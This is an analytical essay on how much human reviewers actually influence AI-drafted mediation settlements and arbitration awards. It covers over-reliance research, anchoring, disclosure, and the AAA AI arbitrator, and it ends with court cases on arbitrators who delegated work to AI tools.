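A human mediator can answer a tenant's calls and take responsibility for the proposal without changing any of the software's figures. Actual human influence is the share of cases that would have ended differently without the mediator.

Suppose a service's software drafts 1,000 settlements in a year. A mediator reviews them all, changes the terms of 40 and approves the rest. The mediator's direct influence is 40 ÷ 1,000, or 4%. Spelling corrections don't count because they don't change the terms.

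A figure of 4% does not show whether the review was any good. If 50 drafts contained a serious mistake and each of the 40 changes fixed one, the mediator caught 80% of the mistakes. If 400 drafts contained a serious mistake, the same 40 changes caught at most 10%. To estimate how many mistakes the mediator missed, somebody has to check a sample of the approved drafts.

### What a count of edits misses

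People also influence outcomes before the software writes a draft and after the mediator approves it. Someone decides which disputes the software may handle, and may send cases with signs of violence to a human mediator. Someone also writes the software's instructions. If a senior mediator tells it to always look for a move-in checklist, the tenant's draft may start at $1,500 instead of $1,150, and the reviewer has nothing to correct.

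A mediator may explain the draft once it is written. A tenant who is about to reject $1,150 might sign once she understands how the program valued the carpet. The explanation would then produce a deal without changing the terms. The timing of a mediator's intervention can matter in the same way, since a call on the third day of silence may save talks that would have failed by the tenth.

Suppose that, in the same 1,000 disputes, the checklist instruction changed the terms in 60 cases and a mediator's explanation or well-timed call saved 30 settlements. If these cases are all separate from each other and from the 40 edited drafts, actual influence extends to 130 of the 1,000 disputes, or 13%, more than three times the direct figure of 4%. But the senior mediator who wrote the instruction never saw the tenant's case, so 4% is the better guide if the tenant wants to know how likely her own reviewer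 was to change the draft.

Edits are easy to count because the software can store the versions before and after each one. To measure the effect of the instruction or of having a mediator on call, the service would have to remove one or the other from randomly chosen disputes and compare the results with those of the remaining disputes.

### Six minutes per case

The time available limits how much a reviewer can change. Suppose a mediator spends 30 hours a week reviewing 300 open cases, with the time divided equally. Each case gets six minutes a week, enough to read 1,500 words at 250 words a minute. The tenant's and landlord's messages could easily be longer than that, and the mediator would also have photographs to review.

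A mediator can divide the time unequally, as Dyspute.ai's founder recommends. Spending one minute on each of 240 quiet cases leaves 26 minutes for each of the other 60. This helps only if the quiet cases are safe. The deposit case would be quiet if the tenant accepted $1,150, but one minute is probably too short to find the note about the stain.

The problem also arises outside mediation. Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, says human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can Having a Human Reviewer Make Algorithms Fairer?*).

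### Judges often ignore the advice

Evidence from criminal courts suggests that busy humans do not simply approve whatever a machine recommends. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, and concluded that these tools have had at most a modest effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

The best evidence comes from a field trial of 1,891 cases that randomized whether the judge received a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on nine factors. Judges who received the recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but their rates of wrongly releasing or restricting defendants did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it.

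People can follow advice 70% of the time and still be barely influenced by it. In an invented example, if judges would have made the recommended decision in 68 of 100 cases without the score and made it in 70 with the score, the net change is only two decisions. In a laboratory experiment that measured the change directly, participants altered their prediction in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

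An analysis of 22 observational studies found a larger effect, with the odds of incarceration falling by 37%. If half of all defendants would otherwise have been incarcerated, that would reduce the share to about 39%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the researchers who pooled them rated the evidence as weak.

Familiarity does not seem to have made judges in Virginia more compliant with the state's risk tool for sentencing. A study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the tool's influence declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this should calm fears that such tools lead judges to stop thinking for themselves.

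These results are evidence against assuming that a human reviewer simply approves the AI's output, but they come from a different task. A judge has to make a decision and receives a score as one more piece of information, so a judge who ignores the score decides as they would have without it. A mediator reviewing an AI's draft receives a finished answer, and one who just clicks through has accepted it. Most of the courtroom tools are also simple statistical formulas that give no written reasons, whereas a language model can write half a page of plausible ones.

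### When the advice is wrong

In laboratory experiments, researchers know which advice is correct, so they can see how people respond to mistakes. A good reviewer avoids both *over-reliance*, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance*, which it defines as rejecting correct advice.

In a preregistered experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, 20.8% when it was right and 9.7% when it was wrong. They therefore rejected 28% of the correct advice (20.8 ÷ 75) and only 39% of the incorrect advice (9.7 ÷ 25). They responded appropriately in 63.9% of trials, compared with the 75% they would have achieved by always accepting the AI's advice.

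The experiment also compared four ways of presenting the advice. The presentation changed how often people overrode the advice but not how well they chose.

| | Overrode wrong advice | Overrode correct advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First condition | 43.8% | 32.2% | 11.6 points |
| Fourth condition | 35.4% | 22.6% | 12.8 points |

People in the first condition caught more of the AI's errors, but mostly because they were more suspicious of everything. A service could make its mediators look influential by telling them to distrust the software, but its settlements might get worse.

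The effort needed to correct an AI also affects whether people do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. In many review systems, approval takes one click, while a correction means rewriting the terms and the reasons. A service could reduce this difference in effort by requiring the mediator to write a sentence of explanation for either decision.

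A reviewer sometimes needs to say that the file doesn't contain enough information to decide the matter, for instance because nobody has uploaded the checklist. AI advice may discourage this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments with about 300 people each, in which participants could answer or decline each of six questions. Those who could consult an AI were less willing to decline, even when its advice was wrong and they had a financial incentive to be accurate.

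None of these participants was a professional mediator, and their answers had no real consequences for anyone. An experienced mediator may be better at spotting a bad settlement than a member of the public is at spotting a wrong answer on a screen, but evidence from courtrooms only partly supports this. In a study of 62 judges, some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they gave weight to aggravating circumstances and violent charges. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether someone will misbehave before trial.

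### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) makes the best-known argument against human oversight as a safeguard. Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that they share two flaws. First, people are generally unable to provide the oversight required, since they miss an algorithm's errors and often make decisions worse when they override it. Second, by assuming that people can provide it, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid blame for the harm those algorithms cause.

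Green would put the burden on institutions instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency went ahead. Policymakers have not followed this advice. Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is still becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI.

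The courtroom research suggests that judges do not defer blindly, but that answers only part of Green's objection, which covers bad overrides as well as missed errors. In Virginia, judges departed from the tool's advice in ways that gave Black defendants longer sentences. However, an analysis of the field trial found that mechanically following the risk score's recommendations would have led to decisions that were harsher and more often wrong than those judges made alone, so removing the human would have made that system worse.

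A second reply is to accept that oversight often fails and look for what would make it succeed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) criticises earlier debate for neglecting this question. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) mentions several possible remedies, including choosing and training the overseers, designing their jobs well and limiting how long they work without a break. It also warns that a checklist of such measures may not show whether the oversight reduces risk. A more direct test would be to slip drafts with known errors into the mediator's queue and count how many the mediator catches.

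*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) questions whether a human has to approve every case. It distinguishes a human whose involvement is required for each decision from one who monitors the system and can intervene, and argues that real monitoring may protect people better than perfunctory approval.

Whether a human mediator catches more errors by reviewing fewer cases for longer depends on how those cases are chosen. Suppose 30 of the mediator's 300 cases contain a serious error. Spending six minutes on every case might catch one error in ten, or three in total. Spending an hour on each of 30 cases takes the same time and might catch nine in ten of the errors in those cases. If the 30 cases were picked at random, they would contain only about three errors, so the mediator would still catch about three. If the service could identify 30 risky cases containing half of all the errors, the mediator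 would catch 13 or 14.

Disputants might still prefer the first arrangement, since most people in the 2026 court experiments were satisfied with a brief review. People could therefore find the arrangement that catches the most mistakes less fair.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large provider of private dispute resolution, runs a system in which a human reviews every case. It announced the launch in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The system handles construction disputes between two parties who both agree to use it, and no witnesses testify. This is adjudication, so the parties cannot reject the result unless they agreed at the start that it would be advisory.

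The AAA's own description, *AI Arbitrator*, sets out who checks what.

| Stage | What the AI produces | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Summaries of each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities | The parties, who can correct them |
| Overview | Summaries of the case and the key issues, with a timeline | The parties, whose comments go to the arbitrator |
| Analysis | Summaries of the key issues, then an analysis of each one | The arbitrator, who can edit the summaries and comment on the analyses |
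| Award | A draft award with reasons | The arbitrator, who can approve, edit or rewrite any part |

The parties' checks guard against the kind of mistake in the deposit case. If the summary left out the checklist, the tenant could point this out before any decision. But the parties never see the AI's analyses or draft award, so only the arbitrator can catch the error if the AI reads the checklist correctly but reasons badly about it.

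Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, which also selects the human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. The arbitrator must act diligently and in good faith, and the award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback. The rules do not set a minimum time for the arbitrator's review or specify how much of the original evidence the arbitrator must read. After the award is issued, the arbitrator can correct only clerical and calculation errors.

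The fee gives a rough idea of how long a review might take. A claimant pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's administration and the arbitrator's pay. If the arbitrator received $1,500 of that and normally charged $400 an hour (both invented figures), that share would pay for just under four hours, which is far more than six minutes and enough to read a modest file properly.

The AAA says only the human decides the case. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting any deficiencies in the draft. The AAA's public descriptions do not report how often arbitrators have changed a draft. It may have had little to report at first, since the system had not produced an award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

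The AAA publishes expected savings of 20–25% in time and at least 35% in cost, which it says are based on early testing. It also told Bloomberg Government that cases would take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a reduction of 40–50% (*Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, 2026). Neither estimate shows how much of the saving comes from the arbitrator doing less.

Once there are enough awards, the AAA could compare each draft with the final version, but this would understate the arbitrator's influence. An arbitrator who corrects the summary of a key issue changes what the AI drafts, and may then approve that draft without edits. To measure this influence, the AAA would have to produce a second draft of the same case without the arbitrator's corrections and compare it with the award.

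Humans also shaped the system before it handled any cases. The AAA trained it on past awards, and an official quoted by Mayer Brown (2025) described it as "designed to replicate a human judgment". Mike Pipkin, a construction lawyer and arbitrator, spent part of 2025 testing its outputs with a group of colleagues. In *From Skeptic to Steward*, Pipkin recalls that the developers incorporated the group's feedback week after week. Their testing probably affected more outcomes than any single arbitrator will, but it cannot correct a mistake that first arises in a later case.

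### How an AI's figure can anchor a mediator

A mediator may study a draft carefully and change it, but still end up close to the AI's figure because it was the first number they saw, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite several experiments in which judges were susceptible to anchoring, including one on how irrelevant numbers affect the sentences legal experts choose.

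Judges pay little attention to risk scores, possibly because they still have to work out what sentence a score implies. An AI's settlement figure, however, is in dollars, like the mediator's own answer, so the mediator can just adjust it a little.

A figure is especially likely to have this effect if earlier figures have proved accurate. The Wolters Kluwer blog post on commercial disputes describes its author's test of a language model on twelve anonymised past disputes. The author runs an experimental service called Claudius ADR. The prompts led the model from a summary of the dispute to the possible trial results, their probabilities, an expected value and finally a settlement figure. In all twelve disputes, the figure was within 10% of the amount on which the parties had settled.

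The result is impressive, since the parties had needed months of negotiation and the model had only the documents. But the author obtained it after refining the prompts, apparently on the same disputes, so it may not predict how well the model would do on new ones. Twelve disputes is also a small sample. Even if all of them had been new, a model that misses by more than 10% in about one dispute in five would have a 5% chance of no such misses in twelve.

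A proposal can also match past settlements and still be unfair. If tenants usually settle for too little because they forget about the checklist, a model that predicts settlements perfectly will propose too little as well. A mediator who has seen the model predict the settlement correctly twelve times has less reason to look for this problem in the thirteenth case.

Researchers can measure how much such a figure influences people if they know what those people thought beforehand. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a measure called weight of advice, which is how far people move towards the advice as a share of the distance between their initial figure and the advice. Suppose the mediator would have proposed $1,500 alone, but sees the AI's $1,150 and proposes $1,290. The mediator moved $210 out of a possible $350, so the weight of advice is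 0.6. The service's records would show only that the mediator raised the AI's figure by $140, so the service would count this as a case in which the human changed the outcome.

The mediator could avoid the anchor by writing down a figure before looking at the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that combining independent human and AI judgements produced more accurate decisions than giving people the AI's advice. In the deposit case, the average of the two figures would be $1,325, which is still too low. The $350 disagreement is more useful than the average, because it gives the mediator a reason to go back to the file and find the note about the stain. But the mediator has to read the file to arrive at an independent figure, and six minutes may not be enough.

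## Does a nominal human role mislead disputants?

Suppose a mediator approves the AI's draft in twenty seconds without opening the move-in checklist, and the tenant then signs for $1,150. Whether the service misled her depends on what it told her about the mediator and what she concluded from that.

The service might tell her that her mediator studied both accounts and decided on $1,150. That would be false even if $1,150 were the right amount, because the program chose the figure and nobody studied the accounts.

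The service might instead print "reviewed by a mediator" under the proposal. The label is true, because a mediator did look at the draft, but the tenant may conclude that the mediator also read her messages and checked the photographs.

A mediation service might tell a disputant that an AI program wrote the proposal and that a mediator looked at it for twenty seconds without opening any documents. If she signs anyway, she has knowingly accepted a nominal human role. A critic can still object to the arrangement, but cannot say that it deceived her about the mediator's work.

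### How a true label can mislead

Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, distinguish between a human who influences automated decisions and one who only appears to. They call the second case "skeuomorphic humanity". In design, a skeuomorph is a feature kept from an older technology only as decoration, such as the shutter click of a phone camera that has no shutter.

A human role can be nominal even when a real person fills it. One example is a clerk at a motor vehicle office who turns a driver away for bringing a digital insurance card instead of a paper one. The driver sees a human face and thinks a good argument might help, but the clerk has no authority to make an exception.

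The mediator in the deposit case had the authority to change the figure but didn't use it, so the tenant's mistake would be about how much work the mediator did. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues note that people may recognise that a human is involved but misunderstand the role, a possibility they set aside to keep their model simple. This misunderstanding may well be the most common problem in hybrid mediation, since a service has little reason to lie if a true label has the same effect.

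In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* lists several things people may wrongly infer from a human's presence, using the example of an imaginary hospital where doctors review treatment plans from a tool called DocBot. Patients may think that a doctor's approval makes the diagnosis more accurate, that the doctor can explain it, and that the doctor can change it. In the deposit case, the tenant would be right to think that the human can change the result, but wrong to think that human approval makes it more accurate. She could find out whether the human can explain it by phoning to ask how the program valued the carpet.

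Even a careful review can leave the outcome unchanged. GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found invented legal authorities in an AI-generated draft and prepared a corrected version. The court still received the uncorrected draft. By his account, that draft could truthfully have been described as "reviewed by a lawyer", even though it still contained the errors he had found.

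A service can also mislead people by not disclosing that they are dealing with a machine. When Google demonstrated its telephone assistant Duplex in 2018, the software paused and said "mm-hmm" so that the person on the line would not notice it was a machine. After criticism, Google announced that a later version would identify itself. Most of the Haifa students who had an automated mediator likewise took it for a person.

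### The human-washing argument

Chen and colleagues (2026) warn about human-washing because participants rated a hybrid court about as fair whether the judge's review was thorough or brief. If people do not respond to the difference, an organisation can make its process look fair without providing careful review, even when the algorithm is badly flawed.

In the deposit service, a mediator who spends an hour reviewing each of 1,000 drafts works 1,000 hours, while one who spends twenty seconds on each works less than six. If tenants rate both services as equally fair, a company that cares only about ratings has no incentive to pay for the other 994 hours.

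But this argument holds even if nobody was deceived about the review. A seminar notice in NJB, a Dutch law journal, calls the two kinds of review "thorough (high involvement)" and "brief (low involvement)". If participants read similar words, those in the second group knew that the review was brief and still found the procedure fair. The result therefore shows that nominal oversight can make a process seem legitimate, but not whether people overestimate what the human does.

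In one respect this is more worrying than deception, because accurate information would correct a false belief but would not change the mind of someone who already has that information and is content.

Participants may still have assumed that the algorithm was good. The published summaries include no version in which participants learned that it was unreliable. The claim that people would accept a brief review even of a flawed algorithm is therefore an inference from their acceptance of a brief review.

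The 2023 experiment by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach gives some reason to doubt that step, because people's belief that the algorithm was accurate seemed to raise their ratings of procedures with little human involvement. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that the algorithm is wrong in one case in 20 and others that it is wrong in one in three, with the same brief human review for everyone. If the ratings barely differ, a brief review can make even a process that people know to be flawed seem legitimate. If the ratings fall sharply at the higher error rate, people accept the brief review because they trust the machine, and a company that hides its error rate is misleading them about the machine rather than the mediator.

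### What would show deception?

Researchers could test whether disputants overestimate the human's influence by asking them to estimate it and comparing their answers with the service's records. For example, they could ask tenants who have signed an agreement, "Out of 100 proposals like yours, in how many did the mediator change the terms?" If tenants guess 35 on average and the records show 4, they overestimate the mediator's direct influence by 31 percentage points.

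Some of that error could come from people's difficulty with percentages. Simpler questions would help, such as how many minutes tenants think the mediator spent on the case and whether they think the mediator opened the photographs. A service whose mediators review cases thoroughly could provide a comparison. If its tenants also guess 35 percent, neither group has learned anything from the label about how much the human did.

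A mistaken belief also has to affect how disputants judge the process. Suppose one group of tenants rates the fairness of an AI-only service at 4.0 out of 7, and a second group rates the same service at 4.6 when it is labeled "reviewed by a mediator". A third group sees the label and also learns that the mediator usually spends twenty seconds and changes 4 drafts in 100. If the third group's rating is 4.2, two thirds of the increase (0.4 of 0.6 points) depended on not knowing those facts. If it is still 4.6, tenants in the second group may have been wrong about the review, but that did not affect their fairness ratings.

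The 2026 experiments partly answer this second question. If people who read an unexplained label imagine a thorough review, telling them that the review was brief should do the service little harm. However, "brief" is a mild word, and people might react more strongly to "twenty seconds", or to learning that the mediator never opened the document that would have won them another $350.

No published study appears to have asked disputants to estimate how much of the work the human did and checked their answers against the records. The nearest evidence comes from *Label Over Logic?* (2026), which studied how labels affect people's judgements of faulty arguments. Participants most preferred comments labelled as human work, followed by "Human+AI", "AI+Human", AI alone and no disclosure. All differences were statistically significant.

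Both hybrid labels name the same two contributors, so participants must have read meaning into the order of the words. They described one arrangement as "AI wrote something and a human gave feedback". A mediation service could therefore improve its image by changing "AI-drafted, mediator-reviewed" to "your mediator, assisted by AI", without changing what the mediator does.

Not all participants believed the labels, though. Some suspected that AI had helped with the "human" comments because they seemed too polished, while others thought a person had written the "AI" comments because they contained typing errors. A tenant who receives half a page of smooth prose ten seconds after her last message may likewise doubt that a mediator contributed much to it. Nobody has measured whether such doubts bring disputants' estimates of the mediator's contribution close to the truth.

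### When people find out later

Research on hidden AI use suggests that the tenant might trust the mediator less after learning how little the mediator did. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, reported in the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, people trusted somebody less after that person disclosed using AI. The researchers' own account in PsyPost, *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility*, adds that trust can fall most steeply when others discover that someone used AI without saying so.

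A mediator who relies heavily on AI therefore has a reason not to disclose this, but risks being found out. If disclosure is certain to lower trust a little and discovery would lower it a lot, silence preserves more trust only when discovery is unlikely. For example, if disclosure lowered trust by a hypothetical 0.5 points and discovery by 1.5, silence would preserve more trust on average as long as fewer than one in three disputants found out. Most tenants never see the service's records, so discovery is probably unlikely unless somebody publishes them.

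These experiments do not establish how disputants would react. They concern people who concealed their use of AI, whereas the tenant may know about the AI and be mistaken only about the mediator's role. They also measured trust in a person, not whether people keep to a settlement. A tenant who has already received her $1,150 might lose all respect for the mediator and still keep the money. If the landlord has not yet paid, he might use the mediator's nominal role as a reason not to pay.

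In one study, people disliked undisclosed sources most, but in another, they trusted people less for disclosing AI use. One explanation for the difference is that a missing label looks suspicious next to other labels, but someone who sees only one document may not notice that it is missing. Disputants usually see only one proposal, so not disclosing the source probably hurts a mediation service less than the first study's ranking suggests.

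### Controls that do nothing

Research on social media offers a possible parallel. *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2018) describes an interview study and an online study of news feed settings. Users were more satisfied with their feed when it had a control, whether or not the control worked. The non-working control was a slider that supposedly adjusted the popularity of the posts but actually shuffled them at random.

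When the feed did not match their expectations, users often blamed themselves. A tenant who believes that a mediator studied her case might likewise blame a disappointing figure on her own poor photographs and never ask whether anyone opened the checklist.

The effect on satisfaction now looks much smaller than it did in 2018, when the fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) asked 762 Americans to browse a Twitter feed for a minute with a working slider, a fake one, no control, or a button that only swapped the first two threads. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two versions was about 0.13 points on the same scale.

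Only people who used a slider seemed to benefit, and just 28% of those given a fake slider used it. Using it raised the estimated chance that they felt in control from 8% to 12%. Hsu and colleagues found no evidence that people value a control they don't use. Follow-up experiments with 123 regular Twitter users found a similarly small effect.

Experiments also cast doubt on a related belief, long held by psychologists, that choosing between identical options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, makes people feel more likely to win. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people, in which choice rarely had this effect unless it really improved the chances.

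The parallel with mediation is loose because a user moves the slider herself, while someone else gives the mediator's approval. The closest equivalent would be a button marked "ask for a mediator" that doesn't reach anyone. The evidence from Twitter suggests that this button would do little for the many tenants who never press it, but people may value it more when they have $1,800 at stake than when they are scrolling through posts.

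Medicine offers a closer parallel to the tenant who knows about the twenty seconds. According to Hsu and colleagues, some placebos help patients even when the doctor tells them the pill contains no active drug, which avoids most of the ethical objections. A review that is openly brief but still makes the process feel fair would work similarly. Unlike a patient whose pain eases, though, a tenant who feels fairly treated but is $350 short has got only part of what she came for.

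### The case for a light human role

A service could defend the 20-second review without claiming that it catches mistakes. The tenant can refuse the proposal, so nobody imposes the AI's figure on her, and a named mediator answers for the result. People in charge often take responsibility for work they have not checked closely, as a head of department does for every letter the office sends. Mediators also have a reason to insist on decent software, because they know complaints will reach them.

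The service could add that people may value human authority itself. In the hiring experiment described earlier, participants liked having a human make the final choice even when AI had already screened out some applicants. If that preference is reasonable, a mediator who could have rejected the draft gives the tenant something she wants, even when the mediator approves it.

Another reason Brennan-Marquez and colleagues mention is that some news should come from a person. Many people think a doctor should deliver a grave prognosis face to face, even if a machine made the prediction. Similarly, a tenant might prefer to hear from a person that she is unlikely to recover her whole deposit. A mediator in this role misleads nobody as long as the tenant understands that the mediator is explaining the software's proposal.

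This defence works best when the service describes the mediator's role accurately. It is much weaker when the tenant sees only a vague label, because her right to refuse protects her less when she doesn't know what the mediator did. Suppose the program proposes $900, but the tenant puts her chances in court at 80%, which makes court worth $950 to her, so she should refuse. Then she sees "reviewed by a mediator", assumes that an expert weighed the evidence, and lowers her estimate of her chances to 60%. Court now seems worth only 0.6 × $1,500 − $250 = $650, so she signs. She consented because she treated a twenty-second glance as expert evidence about her case.

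A fact is material to consent if knowing it could reasonably change the decision, and here it would. Other research suggests that people care who makes a decision in other settings too. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes games in which people withheld trust from partners when they knew that an AI was making the choices. When they were unsure, they behaved as they would with a human. In all but one of the games, the resulting financial loss came entirely from the players' distrust, not from the AI's choices.

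That finding also gives a little support to the case for hiding the AI. If distrust of AI makes people reject deals that would be good for them, hiding it might leave them better off. But the company would be making that judgement for the tenant, and it profits when she signs.

### When the mediator absorbs the blame

The promise of a named, accountable human can also fail. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people often blame the nearest human operator for the failures of an automated system that the operator had little control over. In Elish's analogy, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

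One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with a filter. Early newspaper reports nevertheless blamed the accident mainly on human error.

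In a mediation service, the company chooses the software and sets the number of cases per mediator, which determines how much time each case gets. Suppose its program overlooks the move-in checklist in dozens of disputes and the tenants complain. The company could dismiss the mediator who approved the drafts, announce that it has dealt with the problem, and keep the same software and caseload. The tenants would have somebody to blame, even though the company was best able to prevent the next mistake. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls a human with no real influence "a human fig-leaf for automated decisions".

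Experiments support part of Elish's argument. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 people judged a bank's lending team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The descriptions gave no reason to blame one teammate more than the other. On a scale from 0 to 100, people held a human with an AI teammate 7 to 14 points more responsible than a human with a human teammate. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the employee.

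Participants apparently saw the AI as less free to act differently, and so placed more responsibility on the person. This fits the idea of a crumple zone, but participants were not told that the employee had little control. People who learned that a mediator had twenty seconds per case might blame the company instead. The studies were not preregistered, and all concerned bank loans.

Whether overseers accept responsibility may depend on how much freedom the system leaves them. *Don't blame me* (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated drone through ten critical situations, each with six possible actions, to test the effects of a support system that restricts the available actions, sometimes wrongly. The restrictions did not change how much responsibility participants assigned to the AI or its developer. The study recommends giving overseers the knowledge and control that real responsibility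 requires. A mediator who has full authority to rewrite the proposal but no time to read the file lacks that knowledge.

Responsibility without close scrutiny can still be useful if it falls on the people who control the system. A company that compensates tenants for errors has a reason to fix its software or reduce caseloads, which a mediator working alone can't do.

### Perceived and deserved legitimacy

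All the experiments on fairness and legitimacy measure what people believe about a process. Whether the process deserves that belief depends on other things, such as how many serious mistakes it corrects, whether the parties can really be heard, and whether they are told the truth about how it works.

Disputants can see a process as more or less legitimate than it is. Tenants might well prefer that a human glance at every draft rather than carefully study the riskiest cases, even if glancing catches fewer errors. A company can therefore raise perceived legitimacy while making the process worse. Disputants may also place more trust in a mediator who hides using AI than in one who admits it, although the one who admits it deserves more.

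Appearances have some value. American judges must step aside from a case if they merely appear biased, because the appearance alone can damage confidence in the courts. But this rule supplements the requirement that judges actually be impartial and does not replace it. By the same reasoning, a visible human role can be a worthwhile addition to a sound mediation process, but it cannot make up for an unsound one.

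The value of human authority is harder to judge. If a tenant simply prefers that a person make the final decision on a proposal before she sees it, a mediator's approval may deserve some of the credit she gives it, even if the mediator corrects nothing. Surveys can show that she has this preference, but not how many uncorrected errors she could reasonably accept in exchange. She is in the best position to decide that, provided she knows roughly how many errors there are.

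The distinction also changes how to read the result for Black liberals, for whom the hybrid court in the 2026 experiments closed only part of the fairness gap. If a brief review corrects few of the algorithm's mistakes, they may have judged it more accurately than the participants whom it fully reassured. A court that wants higher ratings might still see their remaining doubt as a problem to overcome.

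## What do law and professional rules require of the human, and what must parties be told?

In April 2026, a Canadian court set aside an arbitration award because it found that the arbitrator had handed part of his job to AI. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes it as the first publicly reported ruling of its kind.

The Quebec Superior Court's judgment in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) concerned a care provider called Osman. Osman claimed about C$1.2 million from a Montreal health authority for beds it had made available before its first resident arrived. The authority refused in 2021. Osman then had 90 days to give written notice of a disagreement, but the association representing it gave notice almost three years later. In July 2025 the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, heard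 both sides for half a day on whether the notice was too late. A month later he ruled that it was, without considering whether the authority owed Osman the money.

### An award resting on invented authorities

Jeanniot's award cited five authorities to show that such deadlines are valid: a scholar's article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award. Nobody could find the article, and the other four did not exist. The reference numbers of the three court decisions led to unrelated cases. These five were the only authorities behind the arbitrator's own reasoning, since the award's other citations appeared in its summary of the parties' arguments.

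The health authority argued that the court needed expert evidence before it could conclude that AI was involved. The judge, Martin Sheehan, disagreed and applied the ordinary civil standard, under which a fact only has to be more likely than not. He concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and given up his role of checking the result.

Quebec law lists failure to follow the agreed procedure as a reason to set aside an award, but not the use of AI. Sheehan reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's decision. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, so that an award reflects only their opinion. They may use research assistants, translators and reliable AI tools, as long as they remain responsible for the reasons.

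Sheehan also cited an older argument that people often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to write down reasons for it. If that is right, an arbitrator who approves a finished AI draft misses a chance to change their mind, even if they read it carefully.

Jeanniot's conclusion may well have been correct. Sheehan rejected a separate claim that the deadline was unlawful, because Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar deadline. He set the award aside anyway, because a party could reasonably believe that checking the citations would have made the arbitrator reconsider.

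Mayer Brown quotes Jeanniot as telling Global Arbitration Review that he drafted the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities and did not check them. If so, he had already done the thinking that writing is supposed to force, and the AI may not have affected the outcome. The fake citations would then still show that he failed to check the tool's work, but they would be poor evidence that he let it decide the case.

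The judgment does not mean that every award containing a false citation is invalid. Sheehan said that a court might reach a different result if the AI's role was minimal or concerned a less important issue. Courts in other countries might also treat the same award differently. In England, the losing party would have to show that the irregularity caused "substantial injustice", which is difficult if the arbitrator would have reached the same result without it. French law requires an arbitrator to be a natural person, and a French court could annul an award if the AI effectively made the decision.

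Delegation to AI may be hardest to detect when the AI makes no obvious mistakes. *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* (Simson, 2026) raises this problem about the Canadian ruling. Suppose 100 arbitrators sign AI-written awards without reading them, and the software invents an authority in three of the awards. The losing parties in those three cases could use the Canadian approach to prove delegation, but those in the other 97 would have little evidence. As AI tools invent fewer citations, this kind of evidence will become rarer even if arbitrators review no more carefully.

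### LaPaglia v. Valve

An American case shows how weak the evidence of AI use can be without invented citations. John LaPaglia, a customer of the online game store Steam, said its owner, Valve, had broken competition law and made him overpay by about $3,267. In January 2025 the arbitrator, Michael Saydah, rejected his claims, which he had combined with those of 22 other people. LaPaglia then asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, arguing among other things that Saydah had outsourced his role to AI.

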